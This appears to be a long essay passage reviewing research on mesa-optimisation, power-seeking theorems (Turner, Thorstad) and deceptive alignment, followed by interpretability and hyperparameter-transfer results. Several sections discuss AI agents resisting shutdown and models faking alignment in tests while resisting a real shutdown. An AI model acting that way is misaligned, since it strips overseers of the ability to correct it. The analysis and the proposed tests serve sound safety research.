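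If all three hold, language models may skilfully pursue objectives that nobody intended.

For the first premise, Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy of evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They also explain why training might produce a mesa-optimiser at all. Suppose training can spend $P$ units of search, and the network will face $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. The network can do $x$ units of search itself in every situation, but building a network that can do this costs training $f(x)$ units. The search available per situation is then

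$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If training has $P = 1{,}000$ units of optimisation power and uses $f(x) = x^2$ of them to build a network that searches with power $x$, the best $x$ is 1 when there are two kinds of situation. When there are 60, the best $x$ is 30, which uses 900 of the 1,000 units. In this model, varied environments therefore favour mesa-optimisers, and few training sets are more varied than web text. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy and its assumptions questionable.

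### The 2023 experiments

The original gradient-descent construction was for networks trained directly on regression problems. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language models by training transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. Each element was a vector, which they multiplied by a matrix $W^*$, usually adding a little noise, to produce the next. They drew a new random $W^*$ for every sequence, always one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The network therefore couldn't memorise the matrix and had to infer it from the earlier elements.

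Their hypothesis was that the network does this by reducing an inner loss:

$$L_t(W)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1}-W s_{t'}\|^2$$

Here $s_{t'}$ is the element at position $t'$. In one dimension, $W^*$ can only be 1 or −1. For the sequence 3, −3, 3, −3, the loss is lowest at $W=-1$, which predicts 3 as the next element.

The evidence was strong for a single linear attention layer. When each token already contained two neighbouring elements, the trained weights had the pattern of one gradient step on this loss. The fit was perfect once von Oswald and colleagues allowed for a learned step size and learned starting weights.

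In a six-layer linear network, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace the 3,200 trained ones. The researchers found the formula hard to interpret as an optimisation algorithm, so they used probes. From layer to layer, the probes could more easily recover predictions of the next element and a version of the current element corrected for how much the data vary in each direction. With that correction, one gradient step solves the regression problem. Both results fit an algorithm the researchers had worked out in advance, in which the network makes the regression problem easier to solve over several layers while also reducing the loss.

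Von Oswald and colleagues then trained standard softmax transformers on sequences whose elements were separate tokens. The first layer learned to copy each element into the next token, which creates the pairs that a regression needs. Probes of the later layers gave similar results, but they couldn't identify a clean algorithm in the weights. The evidence for the most realistic networks therefore comes from probes, which can't establish that a network uses the information they recover.

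According to a footnote in the paper, the trained networks used different algorithms when the sequences converged instead of rotating, which matters for the third premise. The result in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) also depends on the data. The paper proves that training makes a one-layer linear transformer implement one step of gradient descent if the distribution of the first element meets a certain condition. The resulting network recovers the true distribution of the sequences only under a stronger condition. If the algorithm changes with the type of number sequence, it is risky to assume that training on text produces the same one, and tests on pretrained models have not settled the question. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimisation and call for more work outside this controlled setting.

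### From an inner loss to a goal

Even if language models fit small regression models to their prompts, it isn't clear that this makes them optimisers by the 2019 definition. The average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, which is also the number with the smallest total squared distance from all three. A spreadsheet that computes averages therefore minimises a loss, but nobody would say it searches. One gradient step in a linear layer is a borderline case, since the layer computes a weighted sum and never compares candidate solutions. A deep network that improves its answer layer by layer is closer to an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so one could reasonably apply the label or refuse it.

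Whatever it is called, the inner regression lacks the persistence that makes pseudo-alignment dangerous. If one prompt has examples of doubling, the regression arrives at a weight of 2. If the next has examples of halving, it arrives at 0.5, and nothing remains of the earlier solution. The agent in the maze, by contrast, carries its preference for red from one maze to the next.

A defender of the argument can reply that some things do persist across prompts, because the weights always determine which vectors count as inputs, which count as targets and how to measure the error. These fixed choices could be right in training and wrong afterwards, like the preference for red.

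Von Oswald and colleagues trained a seven-layer softmax transformer to predict sequences in which each element determined the next, up to noise. They then gave it regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. Here $x_1$ determines $y_1$, but $y_1$ is unrelated to $x_2$, so a network that fits all neighbouring pairs also fits many false ones. Least squares on this mixture of pairs tends towards half the correct answer as examples accumulate, because the false pairs pull the fitted matrix towards zero. The transformer's error fell in a similar way to the error of this flawed fit. Its predictions improved considerably when the researchers put a specially tuned separator token after each true pair.

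The network's procedure was wrong for the new prompts, as the defender expected, but the result was inaccurate predictions, and a separator was enough to reduce the problem. The network's outputs weren't selected for their effects on anything outside the prompt. To have a worrying goal, a network would have to represent some state of the world and favour outputs that bring it about. Regression on a prompt involves neither, so a proof that a network performs regression doesn't show that it has such a goal.

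Better arguments for hidden optimisers don't use the transformer theorems. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts people may need to reason about optimisation and could reuse that ability to do its own optimising. They also expect mesa-optimisation to be more likely in systems that can save intermediate results and return to them. Language models train on text written by people with goals, and written reasoning now gives them a place to keep intermediate results. Both arguments therefore apply directly to deployed models, although neither establishes what those models do.

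### MesaNet, an optimiser by design

In one recent architecture, nobody has to infer whether the network solves an inner problem. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced attention with a layer that solves a regression problem at every token. Leaving out a factor that makes older tokens count for less, the layer computes

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top)$$

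and outputs $\hat\Phi_t q_t$. The keys $k_i$ are the inputs of the regression, the values $v_i$ are its targets, and $\Lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. With keys of 1 and 2, values of 2 and 4, and a penalty of 1, the solution is $10/(5+1)$, or about 1.67. A query of 3 then gives 5. Plain linear attention would give 30, and least squares without a penalty would give 6.

The layer solves each problem with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an answer step by step and can take more steps on harder sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with up to a billion weights on ordinary text. These models predicted new text better than other recurrent models of the same size, but transformers were still better at recalling details from the context.

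The second and third premises of the argument hold for MesaNet's inner loss, because the model learned from text and runs an iterative optimiser on an explicit objective. This is no reason to think that MesaNet wants anything, since its designers wrote the inner objective, which is to match values to keys.

Training determines how MesaNet produces its keys and values, and what later layers do with the result. If MesaNet had a dangerous goal, it would have to come from those learned parts, which an ordinary transformer also has. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coding the optimisation and learning only the objective might ease some of the problems of mesa-optimisation. MesaNet comes fairly close to that arrangement, at least within a layer.

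### The power-seeking theorem

The other argument is about what an agent does, regardless of what happens inside it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves its theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe decisions, and not about transformers or language models. A Markov decision process has a set of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward the process allows.

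Take a robot that must choose between switching off, which is permanent, and going to work, after which it can stay in the kitchen, stay in the hall or move between them. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so it should settle in the state with the highest reward. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 10, 5 and 0:

| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Optimal place to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
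| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Hall |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Hall |

The robot should avoid shutdown in four of six cases. With 99 rooms instead of two, it should avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which covers every way of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states. If the agent could settle in some state other than shutdown, at least as many rearrangements make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up in shutdown. In the paper, "most reward functions" refers to this count of rearrangements, which doesn't estimate which reward functions developers will write.

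The paper defines the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn future reward from it, across many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the total reward under the best policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction turns the total into an average. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2. From the kitchen, the robot can settle in whichever of two rooms has the higher reward, so the power of being there is the expected value of the larger of two such numbers, which is 2/3.

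More power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is a detour and has only a one-third probability of being optimal.

To reach a conclusion about real systems, the argument needs four premises:

1. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.
2. A capable trained agent behaves as if it maximised its reward function.
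3. The reward functions that developers use resemble the ones in the count.
4. An agent that avoids shutdown or keeps its options open will take power from people.

The theorem establishes the first premise for processes with finitely many states. One defence of the third is that developers may overlook something. A developer who rewards the robot for working in the kitchen and the hall, and doesn't think about shutdown, may leave "off" with a reward of 0. The optimal robot then avoids shutdown, although nobody planned it. This mistake is plausible, but a developer who has thought about shutdown can give "off" the highest reward when someone presses the button. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements of the rewards are more likely than others.

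On the fourth premise, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" says there is not yet a formal understanding of whether or when policies that seek power in the paper's sense tend to disempower other agents. It adds that real policies are rarely optimal and that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Retargetable decision procedures

The second premise is the easiest to attack, since no deployed system is optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For the robot, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for either room turns a setting that leads to shutdown into one that doesn't. They prove that if every setting that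 leads to the first set of outcomes has $n$ distinct counterparts that lead to the second, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the second as to the first. In the robot's table, $n$ is 2.

The new theorem covers far more procedures, including some very unintelligent ones. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death in Pac-Man if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Another picks an ending at random. Both "tend to seek power" in the theorem's sense without having any goal, so we can't infer from this tendency alone that a system is pursuing one.

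Turner and Tadepalli apply the condition to trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with treasures in many rooms. Agents trained with DQN, an older method, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of rewards could redirect them to another room. An agent trained with a method that explores further can find both the key in the first room and a sword outside. It stays if the key is worth more and leaves if the sword is worth more, so swapping the two rewards redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents. Their inference is a reasonable replacement for the second premise, because users want systems they can direct to new tasks.

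Turner and Tadepalli label the step from this game to real-world agents as speculation. Citing Hubinger and colleagues, they suggest that a highly capable agent may come to pursue goals represented inside it. They add that different rewards in training might produce different goals. The power-seeking argument therefore relies on the argument about mesa-optimisers for its link to trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases where their results don't apply or aren't concerning, such as procedures that are not retargetable and AI aligned with human interests.

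Language models would need a separate analysis. Pretraining scores a model on its predictions and gives no rewards for states of the world. Later training often uses rewards, but applying the theorem would still require specifying which outcomes and settings to count, then showing that rearranging the settings redirects the model.

### How Turner narrowed the claim

Turner's wording became more conditional over time. The original paper's discussion warned that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. In the published paper on retargetability, Turner and Tadepalli replaced that condition with the explicit speculation about internal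 goals and added a footnote saying that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely.

The reason, given in the footnote, is that although reward determines how the network's weights change in training, the finished network doesn't necessarily try to obtain reward, especially in situations unlike those in training. For example, the agent that looks for red things was rewarded for reaching doors, but it doesn't pursue doors.

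Turner later went further, saying the original paper made this mistake very strongly. Turner also came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment and added disclaimers to the paper, but remained proud of the mathematics. The proofs still hold, but their lead author stopped accepting the premise that connects the theorem to trained systems. Anyone who cites the theorem as evidence about such systems therefore has to defend that premise without Turner's support.

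### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad mainly disputes the third and fourth premises. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that an existential risk requires agents to seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Money is useful for almost any goal, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Showing that power is useful to an agent therefore doesn't show how far the agent would go to get it.

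Thorstad's most original objection replaces the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the robot can settle in either of two rooms or in any of 100 Dreamland states, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 100 of every 102 cases. By the theorem's own standard, permanent sleep is then optimal for most reward functions.

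One possible reply is that a sensible agent would value all those sleeping states as if they were one. Thorstad has some sympathy for this, but it requires giving up the counting argument, which treats every rearrangement as equally relevant. The alternative is to accept the conclusion, in which case developers could solve the problem by offering their agents a Dreamland. That seems too easy, since a developer has one reward function and gains nothing from what most other reward functions would favour. The objection is more useful for showing that the count depends on how someone divides the world into states.

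Thorstad also objects that counting is a poor guide to how agents with any moral motivation will act. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her, and most rearrangements of the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping. Yet we don't conclude that a decent person will probably harm her. The objection is convincing against the counting argument, but the two sides disagree partly about whether training gives AI systems a decent person's motives.

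Thorstad treats an older theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly. In their model, an agent divides its resources between regions of the universe and takes the resources of any region whose condition it doesn't care about. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and notes that the designers could simply give the region with the humans a large weight in the agent's utility function.

Thorstad's critique is too harsh in treating resistance to shutdown as mainly relevant to agents that are already pursuing something catastrophic. An agent that prevents its operators from stopping it is a safety problem even if its goal is modest, because they can no longer correct its mistakes. A theorem about shutdown could therefore matter without proving that AI would disempower humans, if it applied to trained systems.

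### Evidence that doesn't depend on the theorems

None of these objections shows that the risks are small. A language model could acquire a lasting goal without running gradient descent on its prompt. An agent could resist shutdown because of the particular rewards it received, regardless of what most rearrangements of those rewards would favour. Thorstad concludes only that the argument from power-seeking needs other support, and suggests that less formal arguments might provide it.

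Risk arguments can also start from observed behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one a system appears to pursue from its behaviour. Researchers can study the behavioural objective without settling whether the system contains an optimiser. They could give an agent a task, schedule a shutdown halfway through, and vary the instructions, the task and what the agent would lose by stopping. If the agent repeatedly disabled the shutdown to finish its work, this would be evidence of the danger even if every theorem in this area were irrelevant.

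Good behaviour in such tests would be reassuring but less conclusive. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser understands the training objective well enough to pretend to share it while keeping a different one. A deceptive model might allow every shutdown in a test and resist one it judged to be real. To rule this out, researchers would have to examine the model's internal computation as well as its behaviour.

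## Toy results followed up in large models

Researchers have followed up three results from small or idealised networks in large language models. The first is a rule for copying training settings from a small model to a large one, which many developers now use. The second is a mechanism by which attention heads copy from earlier text. Large models have it too, but other heads matter more for their ability to learn from examples. The third is superposition, an account of how networks store more concepts than they seem to have room for. Researchers now disagree about how much of it applies to language models.

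### Copying the learning rate from a small model

Before training a model, developers choose its learning rate and other hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust. They usually try many values and keep the best, but this is too expensive for a model with billions of weights. Tuning a small model and reusing its values often fails, because the best learning rate changes with width, the number of entries in the vectors that pass between layers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Tensor Programs V* that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

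Their remedy comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. Nobody can build one, but they are easier to analyse because many quantities that vary randomly in a narrow network approach fixed values as the width grows. Yang, Hu and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a sum of $n$ random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by a constant $c$. Before multiplication, the sum is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size. If the best result has a size of about 1, the best $c$ is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000. If $c$ is written as $\alpha/\sqrt n$, the best $\alpha$ is 1 in both cases, so the value tuned on the small sum also works for the large one.

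Learning rates must scale with a different power of the width. Suppose every input to a hidden layer is 1 or −1. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, and for a single example these moves all push an output in the same direction. One step therefore changes the output by about the learning rate times the width. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 0.26 at a width of 256 and 4.1 at 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16 for the wider network makes the two changes equal.

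If the learning rate fell with width across the whole network, a very wide model would hardly learn its embeddings. Each token has its own embedding vector, and at a given learning rate, a step changes that vector's entries by the same amount at any width. With Adam, the maximal update parametrization, or μP, therefore makes the learning rate of hidden and output layers inversely proportional to width but leaves the embeddings' rate alone. It also starts the output weights smaller and divides attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

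Theory alone doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate will then stay the same at realistic widths. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but narrow enough that a larger model is still worth training. Yang, Hu and colleagues found such widths by experiment and call their existence a theoretical puzzle.

### The 6.7-billion-weight test

For their largest test, Yang, Hu and colleagues took a GPT-3 design with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They shrank the width to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and ran a random search for good hyperparameters on this proxy. The search cost 7% as much computation as training the large model. They then trained the large model once with the settings they had found:

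| | Settings from the proxy | Original settings, retrained | Published 6.7B model | Published 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | | |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word. The new model mostly did better than others of its size, though it did worse on LAMBADA when the prompt included several examples. Yang, Hu and colleagues report two flaws in the comparison. The retrained model mistakenly used a different method of encoding positions, and the new model stored numbers in 32 bits instead of 16 because training had kept diverging. Either difference could explain part of the gain.

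Their smaller tests are cleaner because they include a control that copies the same kinds of settings without the rescaling. In the control, training diverged every time, on two translation tasks and two sizes of BERT, an older language model. With the rescaling, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with the published settings. On one of the translation tasks, tuning a model a quarter as wide gave a median score of 35.33, while spending the same computation on tuning the full-sized model gave 35.00.

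This prediction is unusually easy to test. Researchers can train small networks of several widths at several learning rates and see whether the same rate gives the lowest loss at every width. They can check an implementation even sooner by measuring whether the internal vectors change by similar amounts at every width over a few training steps. "Learning rate" also means the same thing in the theory and in practice, whereas researchers testing whether GPT learns by gradient descent disagreed about what to measure. If the copied settings are bad, researchers can soon see it in the large model's loss.

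The test settles whether the copied settings are usable, but not whether they were the best possible for the large model, because nobody searched for better ones at that size. Yang, Hu and colleagues don't expect settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, to transfer, because these need to depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. The theory covers only changes of width, and in their experiments the best size for the starting weights didn't transfer well across depth.

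### A good rule with the wrong explanation

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) checks the theory's assumptions during the training of LLaMA models. The key assumption is that a layer's inputs align with the updates to its weights about equally well at any width, but align less well with the weights themselves in wider networks. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment should then grow with the square root of the width, so a network 16 times as wide would have a ratio four times as large.

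Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly. The ratio soon falls to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks, so both need updates of the same size relative to their weights. But μP gives the wide network smaller relative updates. One reason for the mismatch is that real training often uses batches that are large compared with the width, whereas the theory lets the width grow without limit.

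Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, turns out to correct this. The weights eventually settle at a size where shrinkage balances growth. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay coefficient $\lambda$, the relative size of each update is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides $\eta$ by 16:

| Version of weight decay | Change to $\lambda$ | Relative update afterwards |
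|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | A quarter as large |
| Independent | Multiplied by 16 | Unchanged |

In tests on LLaMA models with up to a billion weights, learning rates transferred well with the independent version and poorly with the standard one. The version that transfers well thus cancels μP's scaling for most of training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly helps by keeping early updates small, and that a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, can largely replace μP.

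Later work partly supports this. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which the benefit appears mostly early in training and lasts longer only with adjusted weight decay. But according to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), some very stable scalings transfer reliably without weight decay, and weight decay alone can't fix unstable ones. It mainly makes the loss more predictable across widths, but very wide models end up with a somewhat higher loss.

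The practical rule still worked, even though its explanation did not hold for most of training. That failure mattered because a developer who trusted the explanation would have had no reason to expect standard weight decay to cause poor transfer in long training runs.

### Induction heads in small and large models

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose that a story mentions "Ada Quill", that each word is one token, and that "Ada" has just appeared again. The mechanism takes two layers:

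1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token's predecessor to its vector. The vector for "Quill" now includes the information that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a token whose predecessor was "Ada". It finds "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

A single layer can't normally do this, because the search depends on information that another head has already moved.

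Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether this mechanism produces in-context learning in general. They measured in-context learning as the difference in a model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models had no such jump unless the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could also include the previous token.

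They also disabled individual heads in the small models, but not in the large ones. They therefore graded their evidence separately by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

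The evidence for large models came mainly from timing and from the behaviour of individual attention heads. In a model with 13 billion weights, for example, some heads that copied repeated text also attended to the corresponding word in a translation. This makes it plausible that such heads do more than copy, but it doesn't show how much of the model's performance depends on them.

Yin and Steinhardt ran the missing kind of experiment on models of up to 7 billion weights and found that disabling function-vector heads damaged in-context learning more than disabling induction heads did. They also found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads and changed during training. This could explain why the timing was misleading, since induction heads may appear when in-context learning takes off and later become heads that do something else.

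The two teams also measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured a difference in loss, which after the jump was about 0.4 in models from 13 million to 13 billion weights. A loss 0.4 lower means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Large models are much better than small ones at using examples in a prompt, so a measure that hardly changes with size must not capture most of that improvement. Induction heads could lower the loss on long texts, where names and phrases recur, without being what lets a model classify film reviews from eight examples.

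Researchers can also find the mechanism in models far larger than those where they first worked it out. But the stronger claim about its importance failed, at least for learning from examples, and Olsson and colleagues had graded their own evidence for that claim lowest.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron here is one of the numbers a feed-forward network computes by applying its first matrix and then the nonlinearity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explains why many researchers stopped studying neurons one at a time. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

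Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their toy model receives a list of features $x$, such as whether a picture contains a car, compresses them into fewer numbers and tries to recover them:

$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

Suppose a network has two features and only one number to store them in. It can store one feature as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If only one feature is present, with a strength of 0.7, the stored number is 0.7 or −0.7 and the network recovers the feature exactly. If both are present at that strength, they cancel and the network loses both.

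The sharing is worthwhile when the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, they collide in only 0.25%, whereas dropping one feature would lose it in 5%. If each is present in 90% of inputs, they collide in 81%, and it is better to store only one. The trained toy models fit this pattern. With five features and two numbers to represent them, they stored two features when every feature was always present and all five when features were rare.

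If language models do this with their neurons, a single neuron will respond to unrelated features, and the features themselves will be combinations of neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find those combinations. For a vector of activations $a$, a sparse autoencoder computes a much longer list of features $f$ and reconstructs $a$ from it:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_ea+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_df+b_d,\qquad \text{loss}=\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

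The last term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from only a few. Anthropic first applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a deployed model at the time, using up to 34 million features, and found features for things such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

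The recognisable features that an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the model uses. Even autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score well on common measures of interpretability. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore tested autoencoder features on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in their training data. Classifiers limited to a few autoencoder features did worse, particularly on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team gave this line of research lower priority.

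This result counts against autoencoders more than against the toy model, because a network could store features in superposition even if autoencoders are bad at finding them.

### Single neurons reconsidered

Work in late 2026 challenged the theory. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its poles. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

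One of the neurons Cammarata describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the things it detects unrelated, while someone who had watched it develop could see how one led to the next. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a count of clean neurons depends partly on how closely related the person counting requires those things to be.

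Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also hides the simplest kind of superposition, in which the toy model stores two features in one number by giving them opposite signs. A neuron that detected cats when positive and cars when negative would count as clean at both poles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure, too, could miss a neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative.

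Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons can be used to make correct predictions. Given a description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because most random text is unrelated to what a neuron detects, such as ships. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. When they disabled a neuron and substituted the simulation, they reversed 73% of the reversible damage.

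Tigges and colleagues also kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations among the model's expert neurons, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
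| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 37.9% | 14,000 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 21.5% | 286,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token, even if each neuron is clear. But the length of an explanation is a separate problem from superposition, which concerns whether the individual parts have coherent meanings.

Neurons already compare well with the trained alternatives in some respects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In the practical tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though they need no extra training. Autoencoders had also disappointed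 Google DeepMind at detecting harmful text.

### The part of superposition in dispute

The late-2026 findings challenge the use of the toy model to explain polysemantic neurons in real networks. None of this refutes the model's basic result, that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions when those features are rare.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The need for compression is much greater there than in the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each share a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. Evidence that neurons have clear meanings therefore doesn't show that the residual stream is free of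 superposition.

The toy model also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that a stronger feature means a longer vector in that direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Changing a vector's length can therefore change the kind of effect it has, as well as the size of that effect. But Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so, like a theorist's constructed weights, it shows what is possible in the network. The features the network learned by itself may be much closer to simple directions.

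### Predictions that could fail

The three results differ in how clearly anyone could have said beforehand what would refute them:

| | Prediction | Measurement in large models | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter transfer | The best learning rate stays the same as width grows | Loss of a 6.7B model with copied settings | Training diverges, or the loss is worse than with the usual settings |
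| Induction heads | Large models have them and use them for most in-context learning | Timing in models up to 13B, disabled heads in models up to 7B | The heads are missing, or accuracy survives without them |
| Superposition | Networks short of room store unrelated features together | Meanings of single neurons, usefulness of autoencoder features | No agreed answer |

The prediction of superposition depends on how many features there are and how rare each one is, but nobody can measure either in a language model. In the toy model, the researchers chose both. Without those numbers, either kind of neuron fits superposition, because a polysemantic neuron looks like evidence for it and one that responds to a single feature can mean that the network had enough room. Tigges and colleagues did name outcomes that would have counted against their view, such as neurons whose strong activations no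 short description could cover. Nobody had set a comparable standard for superposition before researchers spent years building tools based on it.

Changing the size of the network gets around this, because it changes the available room while the training data stay the same. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will mix more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Cammarata reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is the most direct evidence so far against superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, but it comes from an image model, and the person judging the neurons already favoured the conclusion. Repeating the experiment with language models, and with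 judges who don't know the size of the network each neuron came from, would be a much stronger test.
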